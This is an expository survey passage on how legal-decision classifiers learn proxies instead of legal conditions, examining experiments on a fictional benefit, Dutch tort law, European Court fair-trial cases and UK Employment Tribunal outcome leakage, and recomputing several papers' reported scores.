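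Johnston and Governatori knew that the rules omitted the contribution condition, but they still thought that the rules corresponded closely to the original conditions and that a law worker without technical training would find them easy to understand. The rules are easy to understand, but under them someone who had never made a contribution would receive the benefit.

Their distance rule is also odd. As printed, it refuses in-patients in nearby hospitals, who are the ones that qualify. A program that did this would turn away half of all eligible claimants and could not be more than 75% accurate, so somebody must have swapped a feature's values in the coding or the printing. A reader can spot the contradiction at once but can't tell from the rule alone where the mistake occurred.

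These results show that a readable model can still rely on proxies. Bench-Capon calculates that CN2's rules on capital, age, absence and spouse cover all but about 17 of the refusals among the 1,680 learning claims, and from those 17 it would have to learn ten rules on contributions and two on distance. The rule's other conditions stand in for the missing ones, as they did in the neural networks. The type of model affects which conditions go missing. CN2 learned the age limit of 60 exactly from the kind of data on which two of Bench-Capon's three networks learned to ignore age. Networks are better suited to adding up contribution years, because each node already computes a weighted sum.

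Because the rules are readable, any benefit officer can see and question an unwanted one, like the rule about people over 89. A missing condition is harder to notice, because a short list of correct rules may look complete to anyone who doesn't already know the condition.

### Two offices arguing over a claim

In the PADUA system, two programs argue about how to decide a claim, each drawing on its own office's past decisions. Each program finds association rules in those decisions and offers them as reasons, and the other can reply with an exception or a better rule. Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen (2009) tested the system on an invented housing benefit with similar conditions, including contributions in three of the last five years.

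Contributions caused trouble here too. One claimant had paid in years three, four and six, which left him one year short because the sixth year doesn't count, but one of the offices wrongly counted it. The program arguing for refusal lost after 30 moves because it could cite only individual unpaid years, and the opposing program always had an answer. When the researchers had the programs settle whether he had paid enough contributions before arguing about whether he was entitled, the program arguing for refusal won in eight moves. But a person had to tell the programs to treat "enough contributions" as a separate question.

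PADUA did better when the errors were consistent. In another experiment, each office had decided a third of its cases wrongly, one by paying men from the age of 60 and the other by reading an exception for the armed forces too broadly. PADUA decided 93% to 96% of claims correctly, depending on which office's program argued for payment. An ordinary decision tree trained on the pooled files did as well, at 96%. It was more useful to run 1,500 new claims twice, with each office's program arguing for payment in turn. The two runs disagreed on 288 claims, and both were wrong on only five of the 1,500, so an official who checked just the disagreements would catch nearly all the errors. This depends on the offices making different mistakes, because the runs would not disagree over a condition that both offices had misread in the same way.

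### Neural networks trained with reasons

ABCN2 can require a rule to include the expert's reason because its rules are explicit lists of conditions. A neural network has no such list, so researchers have to supply the reason another way. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) marked the part of each training image that justified its label. They then alternated between ordinary training and a step that moved the network's internal features closer to those it computed from the marked part alone.

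In one task, networks had to tell simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. To check what the networks had learned, Tao and Shokri tested them on the heads alone, as bare triangles and circles. With 50 balanced training images, networks trained on labels alone scored 59% and those trained with reasons scored 77%. With 1,000 images, the scores were 85% and 92%. But when only one training image in ten was a fox, the advantage of training with reasons disappeared by 1,000 images.

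The networks could also use other parts of the picture. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that they cannot restrict a model to the right reasons. The same limitation allows "blond and rich" in the credit example.

How much a reason helps depends a good deal on how it is added to training. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added cues that correlated with the label, such as a coloured square in the corner. They then tested the networks on pictures where the cues were random. Penalising a network when its feature attributions fell outside the clothing made the attributions look much better but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised it by up to 4.8 points. This worked best for cues that could be cut away, like the square, and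 less well for a tint over the whole picture.

So a developer who trains a benefit network to give age a high attribution score should not assume that the network applies the age limit. The more effective method is harder to transfer to benefit claims, because the proxy in fail-many data is the rest of the rule, which cannot be removed from a claim. The nearest equivalent would be to take a claimant refused for her age and change her other details until she meets every other condition. This would make her a fail-one case, but making the changes requires knowing the whole rule. Marking "age" and "sex" as the relevant features would still not give the network the thresholds of 60 and 65.

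*Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of choosing which cases an expert should explain, with reasons supplied for only a small part of the training data. It compares picking cases where the network is unsure of its answer with picking those where its attributions are concentrated on a few features, on the theory that a network relying on a simple shortcut tends to be confident in its answers. The second method could in principle uncover a proxy that causes no errors in the training data, which Možina's procedure cannot. On pictures of digits, it beat the selection of unsure cases for all four types of network. On artificial graphs, it did better for two types and worse for the other two. For one type, random selection was best on both datasets. Accuracy on the artificial graphs often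 varied by ten or twenty points between runs, so these comparisons are weak evidence.

### Whether the expert must already know the rule

Aikenhead's objection to the 1993 experiment also applies here, because an expert who can supply the reasons could have written the rule. Možina and colleagues reply that explaining one decision is easier than stating a rule for all of them, and that offices usually record a short justification anyway. Their procedure also selects the few claims worth explaining, which here were six out of 1,680.

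The reply works particularly well for refusals, because a clerk can give a complete reason ("she is under 60") without thinking about the other five conditions, whereas a complete reason for an approval would have to list all six. In the experiment, every claim that needed explaining had been refused.

Somebody still has to translate the clerk's note into the program's features, for example by turning "insufficient contributions" into particular unpaid years. The expert's first explanation shows how easily this can go slightly wrong. The experiment included no mistaken reasons, so it did not measure how much damage they would do.

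Recorded reasons pose a harder problem when a researcher uses rule learning to check whether an office's practice departs from the law. An official who rejects claims out of prejudice will presumably record a lawful ground. If the researcher gives ABCN2 that ground as the reason, the program has to build its rule around it, and the rule will look more lawful than the practice. For this purpose, it is safer to learn a rule from the decisions first and then compare it with the recorded reasons.

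## Dutch tort law, where a rule has exceptions

The hospital-visit benefit is fictional, and its conditions have no exceptions. In 2021 Steging and colleagues also ran their tests on a real law with two exceptions, the part of the Dutch Civil Code that governs when a person who harms someone must pay for the damage (tort law). The rule uses ten yes-or-no features, so there are only 2^10 = 1,024 possible cases, and anyone can list them all with the right answers. The list also shows exactly how much evidence the networks had for learning each condition.

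### Two articles, five conditions

Under article 6:162, a person must repair the damage he causes by an unlawful act that can be imputed to him, meaning that he is answerable for it. An act is unlawful if it violates someone's right, a statutory duty or an unwritten rule of proper social conduct. It can be imputed to a person if he was at fault, if the law makes him answerable, or if common opinion does. Verheij (2017), in *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases*, illustrates the last ground with a driver who swerved to avoid a roe deer and hit an oncoming car. The Dutch Supreme Court found him not at fault but still held him liable.

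The first exception is a ground of justification, such as an order from a police officer, which makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful. The second, in article 6:163, is that a person doesn't have to repair damage if the norm he violated was not meant to protect against that kind of damage. Verheij's example is a dentist who loses business to an unlicensed dentist nearby. He can't recover his losses on the ground that his competitor has no licence, because the licensing rules protect patients, not other dentists.

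Steging and colleagues turned Verheij's analysis into a formula:

duty to repair = c1 and c2 and c3 and c4 and c5

| Condition | Formula | Meaning of the features |
|---|---|---|
| c1, causation | cau | the act caused the damage |
| c2, imputability | ift or ila or ico | imputable because of fault, law or common opinion |
| c3, unlawfulness | vun or (vst and not jus) or (vrt and not jus) | the act violated unwritten law (vun), a statutory duty (vst) or a right (vrt); a justification exists (jus) |
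| c4, damage | dmg | someone suffered damage |
| c5, purpose | not (vst and not prp) | the statutory duty was meant to prevent such damage (prp) |

Zheng and Verheij describe a simple case in *Rules, Cases and Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Law*. John visits Mary, makes a clumsy movement and breaks her Chinese vase, which was worth €900. Mary suffered damage and John's act caused it, so c4 and c1 hold. His fault satisfies c2, and his unjustified violation of her property right satisfies c3. He breached no statutory duty, so c5 holds whatever the value of prp. All five conditions hold, so John has to pay.

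If John had broken the vase on a police officer's orders, jus would be true. The violation of Mary's right would no longer make his act unlawful, c3 would fail, and he would owe nothing. But if he had also violated an unwritten rule of proper conduct, he would still owe damages under the formula, because jus has no effect on vun.

### Which condition is which

The names in the table follow the statute. Steging and colleagues swap two of them, calling c2 unlawfulness and c3 imputability. This matters because their main finding is about imputability, but the sizes of their test sets show which condition they tested.

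The five features vun, vst, vrt, jus and prp can combine in 32 ways. Of these, 16 satisfy both c3 and c5, eight fail only c3, six fail only c5 and two fail both. The three grounds of imputability can combine in eight ways, and all but one satisfy c2. A duty to repair also requires causation and damage, so it exists in 7 × 16 = 112 cases and not in the other 912.

A single-condition test set for imputability varies the three grounds while all other requirements for a duty are met. It has 8 × 16 = 128 cases, of which 112 (87.5%) carry a duty. The corresponding set for unlawfulness has 7 × (16 + 8) = 168 cases, of which 66.7% carry a duty. The paper gives the same sizes and percentages for the sets it calls Imputability and Unlawfulness, so the test sets are named correctly and only the labels on the formula are swapped. Steging's 2022 seminar slides call c2 imputability, but the 2023 dataset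 paper by Steging and colleagues repeats the swap.

### The scores

Steging and colleagues used the same three network shapes as before, now with ten inputs, and again averaged 50 runs. Half the cases in each training set carried a duty. After training on 5,000 cases that covered the whole domain, the networks with one and two hidden layers scored 100% on every test, and those with three scored at least 99.5%. The networks can therefore represent the rule and its exceptions. But every test case had appeared in training, so a lookup table would have done as well, as Steging and colleagues point out, and the scores are no evidence that the networks can generalise.

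They then trained the networks on only 500 cases:

| | Ordinary test | All 1,024 cases | Unlawfulness | Imputability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 98.5% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Two hidden layers | 99.0% | 98.3% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Three hidden layers | 98.2% | 96.8% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Always "duty" | 50.0% | 10.9% | 66.7% | 87.5% |

Steging and colleagues report that these smaller sets cover 35.35% of the possible cases, or 362 cases. A sample has exactly that many different cases if it includes all 112 cases with a duty, many of them repeated, and 250 different cases without one. So the networks had probably seen every case with a duty, and nearly all their mistakes were finding a duty where there was none.

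### Why 91% is a poor score

A network that ignores imputability and always answers "duty" scores 87.5% on the imputability test, so learning the condition perfectly can add only 12.5 points. The networks with three hidden layers scored four points above 87.5%, which is less than a third of the possible improvement.

Only 10.9% of the 1,024 cases carry a duty, so a network that never finds one is 89.1% accurate on the full list. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which 95% of cases are negative, where a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but misses every positive case.

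A common remedy is balanced accuracy, which is the average of two accuracies, one for the positive cases and one for the negative cases:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives right + share of negatives right)

Always answering "duty" gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. If the three-layer networks made all their mistakes on negative cases, their balanced accuracy on the imputability test was about 66%, a much better indication of how little they had learned.

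The survey *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) prefers the Matthews correlation coefficient for very unbalanced data. The coefficient combines the counts of right and wrong answers in each class into one number, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Steging's slides report a coefficient of 0.26 for the three-layer networks.

An even simpler check is to take the cases where the condition fails and count how many the network gets wrong. The imputability test has only 16 such cases.

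### Outputs that do not match the accuracies

Steging and colleagues did examine those cases, and report that the three-layer networks had a mean output of 1 when the act was imputable and 0.875 when it was not. They conclude that the networks wrongly treated the act as imputable in 87.5% of the cases where it wasn't, and "largely ignored the concept of imputability". Always answering "duty" also scores 87.5%, but this is a coincidence. That score is 112 cases out of 128, while the networks' figure is 14 out of 16.

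The 87.5% error rate does not fit the accuracy reported in the same paper. An 87.5% error rate on the 16 non-imputable cases means 14 mistakes, so accuracy on all 128 cases could be at most 89.1%. But the average accuracy was 91.45%, or about 11 mistakes. Even if all 11 were on non-imputable cases, the error rate on those cases would be only 68%.

For unlawfulness the mismatch is larger and in the opposite direction. The paper gives a mean output of 0.018 for the 56 lawful acts in the test set, which amounts to one mistake and an accuracy of 99.4%. But the reported accuracy is 92.96%, or about 12 mistakes. If all of them were on lawful acts, the networks got about one in five of those acts wrong.

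Both mean outputs correspond to whole numbers of cases, 14 out of 16 and 1 out of 56, which would be surprising for averages over 50 runs whose accuracies varied by several points. The outputs most likely come from a single run, although the paper describes them as averages. The coefficient of 0.26 would be correct for a network that makes the 87.5% error if the test set had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, but with the actual 112 and 16, it would be 0.33.

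So 68% is the better estimate of the three-layer networks' average error rate. The same calculation gives 70% for networks with one hidden layer and 45% for those with two. A weaker version of the paper's conclusion about imputability still holds, but the paper's figures overstate how well the networks learned unlawfulness.

### Sixteen cases out of 912

The networks had very little to learn imputability from. Because the domain is finite, the cases that fail on only one condition can be counted exactly. For each condition, the table gives this count, the number expected among the 250 negative cases in a small training set, and the ordinary accuracy of a model that ignores the condition but applies the other four perfectly.

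| Condition | Cases that fail on it alone | Expected in training | Ordinary accuracy if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | 112 | 31 | 93.9% |
| Damage | 112 | 31 | 93.9% |
| Unlawfulness | 56 | 15 | 96.9% |
| Purpose | 42 | 12 | 97.7% |
| Imputability | 16 | 4 | 99.1% |

A network could ignore imputability and still score 99.1% on the ordinary test, which is higher than the average for any of the three shapes. As with age and distance in the hospital-visit data, the other conditions serve as a proxy for the missing one, even though imputability is simple and requires only that at least one of three features is true.

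The networks may have learned little more than the answers to the four or so cases that appeared in training. The other 12 or so of the 16 cases were new to them. If the networks classified the four correctly, the three-layer networks got about 11 of the new cases wrong and the two-layer networks about seven. The three-layer networks would then have made almost no use of imputability on new cases.

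The shortage arises because Steging and colleagues drew cases uniformly from the list of combinations, and only one combination in eight lacks all three grounds of imputability. Four of the other seven have two or three grounds at once, although Verheij's model assumes that a case has at most one. If "none", "fault", "law" and "common opinion" were equally common, a quarter of cases would lack imputability, twice the share in the dataset. Real defendants presumably deny fault often, so court files might contain many more cases that depend on this condition.

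Steging and colleagues did not retrain the tort networks on tailored data. Doing so would be difficult because only 16 cases fail on imputability alone. Training on all 16 would leave none to test whether the network had learned the condition or memorised the answers. A developer could train on eight and test on the other eight, but each test case would then account for 12.5 percentage points of accuracy.

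### Where the formula departs from the law

All these scores measure agreement with the formula, and the formula gets at least one leading case wrong. In the Spitfire case of 1958, a military aircraft damaged an electricity company's power line, and a textile factory lost its power. Zheng and Verheij record that the State breached a statutory duty that was not meant to protect the factory, so vst is true and prp is false. Condition c5 therefore fails, and under the formula there is no duty to repair. The court still held that the State should compensate the factory, because the State had also violated unwritten law by creating a dangerous situation.

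On Zheng and Verheij's account, the purpose exception defeats only the argument based on the statutory duty, so a claimant can still win on another ground. The formula instead lets the exception defeat the whole claim. If the formula followed their account, 35 of the 42 cases that fail only because of the purpose exception would create a duty to compensate, raising the total number of cases with that duty from 112 to 147. A network that scored perfectly on every test in the 2021 paper would therefore decide the Spitfire case wrongly.

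The exception for justified acts also involves a choice of interpretation. Article 6:162, read literally, allows a justification for all three kinds of unlawful act. Verheij instead follows Dutch legal doctrine, which often holds that an act can't violate proper social conduct if there is a justification for it. On that view, no case can have both vun and jus. The dataset still includes 256 such cases, a quarter of the total, and labels 42 of them as carrying a duty, though none of those 42 would carry one under the literal reading.

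Even a corrected formula would leave the hardest judgments to whoever fills in the features. Zheng and Verheij call proper social conduct an open norm, one that leaves much room for interpretation. It is a clear instance of open texture. In a 1965 case, a Coca-Cola employee delivering goods to an Amsterdam café opened a cellar hatch without taking precautions, and a customer on his way to the toilets fell in. To decide whether the employee had acted unlawfully, the Supreme Court weighed how serious and how likely the feared damage was, what benefit the activity had, and how hard precautions would have been.

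In the dataset, all of that is a single yes-or-no feature. Somebody has to do the weighing before the network receives the case, and the network learns only how to combine the findings. The formula also can't express the outcome, because it has only "duty" and "no duty", while the damages were split equally between the company and the customer, who was partly at fault.

The list of features depends on the date of the law being encoded. In a dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 1919, a printer named Cohen had bribed an employee of his competitor Lindenbaum for commercial information. The court of first instance rejected Lindenbaum's claim because only violations of rights and statutory duties then counted as unlawful. The Supreme Court decided that violations of unwritten law counted too. Someone encoding the law before that decision would have had no reason to include vun, and no test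 built from their formula could have revealed the omission.

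## Fair-trial cases with small, inconsistent and incomplete data

Fail-one training data worked well on the hospital-visit benefit, for which Steging and colleagues could generate 50,000 flawless claims. Researchers in AI and law usually have far fewer cases, and real files contain mistakes and gaps. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) tests whether this training data still works under those conditions, using the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights as the rule.

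### The tree of factors

Article 6 is about procedure. A national court can reach the wrong verdict without breaching it, as long as the judges were independent, the accused knew the charge, both sides had equal rights, and the other requirements of a fair trial were met. People who think a state has denied them a fair trial can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon turned the article and its case law into a tree in *An explainable approach to deducing outcomes in European Court of Human Rights* (2020). They extended the tree in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (2023) with help from a specialist in the Court's law. The nodes at the bottom are yes-or-no questions about the case. Each node above them has a formula that depends only on the nodes directly below it. The five issues at the top are whether the applicant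 is a victim, whether the complaint is admissible, whether the proceedings were fair and public, whether the applicant was presumed innocent, and whether the applicant had certain minimum rights.

Steging and colleagues used a version with 32 questions (they call them base-level factors), 14 intermediate factors and the five issues. The version that Collenette and colleagues printed in 2023 differs slightly, with 35 questions and 12 intermediate factors. One of its branches runs like this:

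| Level | Node | Holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The proceedings were fair and public | all six of its intermediate factors hold, one of which is legal certainty |
| Intermediate factor | Legal certainty | the highest court's findings were binding, or the case was reopened for good reason; and no conflicting decisions made the case unfair |
| Intermediate factor | Conflicting decisions | the case law had deep and long-standing differences, and nobody had used the available tools to overcome them |
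| Question | Were there deep and long-standing differences in the case law? | the user answers yes |

If the answer to the last question is yes and nobody had tried to resolve the differences, there were conflicting decisions and legal certainty fails. The whole issue of fair and public proceedings then fails too, regardless of how well the rest of the trial went.

In the tree of Collenette and colleagues, there is no violation if all five issues hold, but Steging and colleagues reverse the labels and call such a case a violation. Taken literally, their labels mean that a state commits a violation when it gives the applicant a fair trial. The reversal doesn't affect the networks' scores, because a network learns equally well whatever the two labels are called. It is simplest to say that a case passes if all five issues hold and fails otherwise. The failing cases include both unfair trials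 and complaints that the Court would have refused to examine.

### Why the cases are artificial

The Court publishes its judgments as prose, so someone has to read each one and answer the questions before a network like this can use it. Collenette and colleagues did this by hand for 40 cases. Their program gave the right outcome in all but one, and they traced that error to one wrongly answered question.

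Doing the same for thousands of cases would be very expensive. For *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) hired 27 final-year law students to label judgments with a related tree. A pilot showed that labelling the lowest level was too demanding, so the students labelled the intermediate factors instead.

Steging and colleagues therefore generated their cases from the tree. This also gave them correct labels and let them add a known amount of error.

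### The Matthews correlation coefficient

They report their results as Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), which appeared briefly in the tort experiment. MCC combines the numbers of passing cases the model gets right (TP) and wrong (FN) with the numbers of failing cases it gets right (TN) and wrong (FP).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The result ranges from −1 for a model that is always wrong to 1 for a perfect one. Steging and colleagues multiply it by 100.

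The coefficient suits unbalanced tests because a model can't score well by getting only the larger class right. In *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023), the example is a collection of 14,910 real Strasbourg cases, where always answering "violation" gives an accuracy of 81.55% but an MCC of 0. (The formula gives zero divided by zero here, which by convention counts as 0.)

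On a test with 900 passing and 100 failing cases, a model that gets every passing case right but only half the failing ones has an accuracy of 95% but an MCC of 69. If the test had 500 cases of each kind, the same error rates would give an MCC of 58. The coefficient still depends somewhat on the balance of the test, so it is safest to compare models on the same test set.

### Results with 5,000 complete cases

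Steging and colleagues trained small networks on 5,000 fail-many cases, half of which passed. They tested them on 5,000 new cases of the same kind and on a single-condition test set for each issue. Then they retrained the networks on fail-one data. These are the average coefficients over 100 runs:

| Test set | Trained on fail-many | Trained on fail-one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.49 | 99.90 |
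| Victim | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Admissible | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Fair and public | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Presumed innocent | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Minimum rights | 94.94 | 99.08 |

On a balanced test, an MCC of 93.09 corresponds to about 170 mistakes in 5,000 cases, and an MCC of 98.34 corresponds to about 40. On the ordinary test, the fail-many networks made only about 13 mistakes.

The two weak scores are on the most complex issues. The other three issues each depend on one to three questions that must all be answered favourably. Fair and public proceedings include a condition much like the distance condition in the hospital-visit benefit. A public hearing and judgment satisfy it if there was no reason for privacy, but both must be private if there was.

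Even so, the gap is far smaller than in the hospital-visit experiment, where networks with 99.8% ordinary accuracy scored about 60% on age. The number of issues helps explain this. Five issues can fail in 31 combinations. If the program made each combination equally likely, one failing case in 31 would fail on a given issue alone, or about 81 cases in a training set of 5,000. A network that ignored that issue would lose 1.6 points of ordinary accuracy, and its MCC would drop to about 97. In the hospital-visit data, ignoring age lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points. The fail-many networks scored 99.49 here, so they can't have ignored any issue completely.

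### Fewer cases

Next, Steging and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 10 to 40,000 cases. Both kinds of network improved with more data, on both the issues and the ordinary test. Fail-one training was better throughout, and its advantage was largest with small training sets.

The same assumption about the 31 combinations shows why:

| Training cases | Fail on a given issue alone, fail-many | Fail on it alone, fail-one |
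|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 81 | 500 |
| 40,000 | 645 | 4,000 |

Fail-one data always contain about six times as many of these cases. This makes a large difference when there would otherwise be only two examples, which are hardly enough to learn anything about an issue with a dozen questions. With 645 examples, a network has already learned most of what it can, and both kinds of network score close to the maximum.

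Steging and colleagues also dropped their earlier requirement of high ordinary accuracy, and found that tailored data improved even networks that performed poorly.

### Flipped facts

To make the data inconsistent, they flipped a share of all the yes-or-no answers without changing the labels. They raised the share from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. Even at 5%, only about one case in five would be unchanged, because each case has 32 answers.

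Scores fell on every test as errors increased. Fail-one training gave better results on the ordinary test only while fewer than 30% of the answers were wrong, and on the issue tests only up to about 40%. Near 50% the answers carry almost no information, and above it the networks began to learn the tree with its answers reversed. Steging and colleagues conclude that tailored data help however inconsistent the data are, because they say real datasets rarely have more than 30% of their facts wrong.

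Fail-one cases are probably more fragile than fail-many cases. If an applicant's complaint fails only because he wasn't a victim, flipping that one answer removes the only reason for the label, whereas a fail-many case usually has other reasons left.

Random flips are also milder than the errors that motivate the paper, which are consistent because a court would now decide a whole group of old cases differently. Steging and colleagues suggest flipping labels or groups of related facts as more realistic tests.

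The paper gives conflicting sizes for these training sets: 50,000 cases in its description of the data and 5,000 in its account of the experiment. The same discrepancy affects the training sets with missing facts. If the larger number is right, the results provide little evidence about data that are both scarce and inconsistent, a combination no other experiment covered.

### Missing facts

A network needs a number for every input, so Steging and colleagues recorded an unknown answer as 0.5, halfway between no and yes. They again removed a growing share of answers at random. Scores declined, but the fail-one networks kept outscoring the others until all the answers were missing and no network could tell the cases apart.

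In real judgments, missing facts are rarely random. When Collenette and colleagues coded *Moser v. Austria*, the text did not mention whether the applicant had been informed in a language she understood. They assumed that she had, because she would otherwise have complained. If a judgment doesn't mention a guarantee, the state usually respected it, so the omission is informative. In the experiment by Steging and colleagues, however, the program might delete the one answer that made a case fail and keep the label "fail". They concede that in practice only irrelevant facts should be missing, so their handling of missing data made the test harder than it would be with real cases.

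### The costs of tailored data

Fail-one training changes how often each kind of case occurs. In the hospital-visit experiment with 2,400 cases, this lowered ordinary accuracy by three points, whereas here ordinary performance improved slightly. The networks had more examples per condition this time and no irrelevant features. A network that detects each failure when it occurs alone should also reject a case with several failures.

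But a network trained this way can't learn how common each failure is in real cases. Half of its training cases pass, and if the program spread the failures evenly, unfair proceedings are as common in the data as applicants who aren't victims. So a lawyer could not read the network's output as the probability that a real complaint will succeed.

Generated cases can be unrealistic even before anyone tailors them. In the printed tree, 16 combinations of answers satisfy the condition on public hearings, and in 15 of them the hearing was private. If the program chose evenly among the 16, only about one in 16 of the cases satisfying this condition would have a public hearing, although public trials are standard.

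The method also requires the rule, which here is the whole tree. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that the tree itself would give better decisions and explanations than their networks.

A less obvious limit is that the data were tailored to the five issues and not to the questions under each issue. In the printed tree, an applicant had his minimum rights only if 11 answers were all favourable, and one of those answers concerns free access to an interpreter. If the answers within a failing issue are random, only one of the 2,047 failing combinations fails because of the interpreter alone. A test set with 2,500 failing cases would contain about one such case. A network could therefore ignore interpreters and still score above 99 on minimum rights, using the other ten answers as a proxy. A developer with the tree could fix this by generating cases that fail on a single answer, but would also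 need a test set for each answer.

As with the tort formula, a test built from the tree can't show whether a network learned a condition that the tree leaves out. The tree that Mumford and colleagues developed for the same article includes the right not to incriminate oneself and a requirement that the authorities obtain evidence fairly, but the tree that Collenette and colleagues printed includes neither. A network could score 100 on every test derived from the printed tree and still approve a trial that relied on a forced confession.

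### Real judgments

Nobody seems to have published a test of tailored training data on real cases. *Annotated insights into legal reasoning* (2024) provides the students' labels for 695 Article 6 judgments and notes that the 2023 experiment used a model of the law independently of those cases. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, trained a language model on real Article 6 judgments, but their aim was to compare ways of handling uncertain labels.

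One obstacle is extracting the factors from the text. Mumford and colleagues trained language models to identify the factors relevant to a case from its description of the facts. At the lowest level, accuracy averaged 88.2%, slightly below the 90.0% achieved by always giving the more common answer. The average MCC was 32, against 0 for that baseline, so the models had learned something, but not enough to supply reliable inputs. Their errors would also be concentrated in the rarer factors, unlike the evenly spread flips in the 2023 experiment.

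A researcher can't generate real cases, but she could select judgments in which only one issue failed, and there may be many of these. Collenette and colleagues coded ten cases in 2020, five of which were violations. In all five, the failures they list belong to a single issue, fair and public proceedings. This fits Bench-Capon's argument that real claims resemble fail-one data, but it also means that none of the five failed only on the presumption of innocence. Mumford and colleagues found that most issues did not come up in most judgments, so a researcher might find hundreds of examples for one issue and only a handful for another.

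## Employment tribunal judgments that give away their outcome

Researchers who want to predict real cases usually have to use published judgments, which judges write after deciding the case. A description of the facts taken from a judgment may therefore hint at who won. Such hints are a form of leakage, which is information in the input that gives away the answer and would not be available when predicting an undecided case. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how far leakage explains the success of models that predict decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The Cambridge-led team used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments.

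### From a judgment to a labelled claim

One judgment often decides several claims. In *Mr R Baseby v SK Landscapes Maintenance Ltd* (London South Tribunal, 2024), the judge dismissed a claim for unfair dismissal because the tribunal had no jurisdiction. A claim for unauthorised deductions from wages succeeded, and the employer had to pay £1,682.23, less tax. In the Cambridge dataset's format, a judgment like this supplies two entries, one labelled "Loss" and the other "Win".

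Each entry contains two short texts. The first is a summary of the facts, about 80 words long, taken from an earlier project, *The CLC-UKET Dataset*. Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 extract the facts from each judgment and leave out the outcome, which is why they called their task prediction. In the second, another language model, DeepSeek, names the claim, typically in about four words, for example "discrimination due to age". All the claims in a judgment share the same summary, so a model can distinguish a winning claim from a losing one in the same judgment only by those few words.

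DeepSeek also labelled the 32,030 training claims, using the judgments. A human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims after reading the full judgments. Over the whole dataset, 39.5% of claims are wins, 48.8% are losses and 11.7% are "Other", which covers interim decisions such as an order to submit more evidence. No judgment has claims in both the training set and the test set.

### Macro-F1 and the human comparison

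Watson and colleagues report their results as macro-F1, which combines two measures for each label. Precision is the share of claims given a label that really have it. Recall is the share of claims with that label that the model found. For each label,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels. A model that always answers "Loss" gets an F1 of 0.66 for that label and 0 for the other two, so its macro-F1 is only 0.22.

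The best model, which scored 0.623, was a simple one that gives a weight to each of the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases and adds up the weights of those that occur in the text. DeepSeek scored 0.47 predicting outcomes without examples and 0.54 with five. Two PhD students in employment law, who saw the same summaries and claim names, scored about 0.51. According to the paper, every model beat the students, but in its own figures DeepSeek without examples scored lower than they did.

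This comparison somewhat favors the models. "Other" makes up about an eighth of the claims but a third of the score, so anyone who never gives that answer stays below 0.67, however well they judge the rest. A lawyer can't easily tell from a few sentences about the dispute whether a judgment was interim, because that depends on the stage of the proceedings. The best models had also trained on 32,030 outcomes, while the students' instructions suggested spending about a minute and a half on each claim.

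### Leaky and clean claims

While predicting the outcomes, the students marked claims whose text revealed the answer. Of the 1,128 test claims, 289 (25.6%) were marked by at least one student. The instructions to GPT-4 to omit the outcome had therefore failed for about a quarter of the claims.

Nearly all the trained models scored substantially higher on these leaky claims than on the clean ones. A model that used only single words scored about the same on both groups, which suggests that the leaky claims were not simply easier, for instance because more of them were about missed deadlines. If they were, this model would probably have scored higher on them too. Watson and colleagues explain that it usually takes several words to give away an outcome. In employment law, the word "dismissed" alone can describe what happened to the claim or to the worker.

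The students had written instructions to mark only outcomes that the text stated explicitly, but the paper describes the leaky group as including implicit hints. Some clean claims may therefore contain subtler clues. If so, the gap between the groups understates the effect of leakage.

### Two hundred revealing phrases

To find out which phrases were responsible, Watson and colleagues used DeepSeek to flag which of the 5,000 phrases plausibly disclosed an outcome, and it flagged 200. In the best model, these phrases had very large weights more often than the others. "Claimant failed to" counted strongly towards a loss, and "unauthorised deduction from" towards a win.

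They then ran three tests on this model, whose macro-F1 on a scale of 100 was 62.27:

| Phrases available in training | Phrases available in the test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 | Only the 200 | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 | All except the 200 | 60.85 |
| All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.62 |

A model given only the 200 phrases still beats the law students. Yet a model trained on everything loses only 1.4 points when the phrases are removed from the test, and a model trained and tested without them scores only 0.65 points lower than the original. If these were points of accuracy, they would amount to about 16 and 7 claims out of 1,128. Differences that small could easily change with another sample of test claims.

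The results are compatible because the 200 phrases and the other 4,800 carry much of the same information. The model can therefore score fairly well with only the 200, and almost as well without them as with all 5,000. The hospital-visit data had a similar redundancy, where four conditions were nearly as informative as six.

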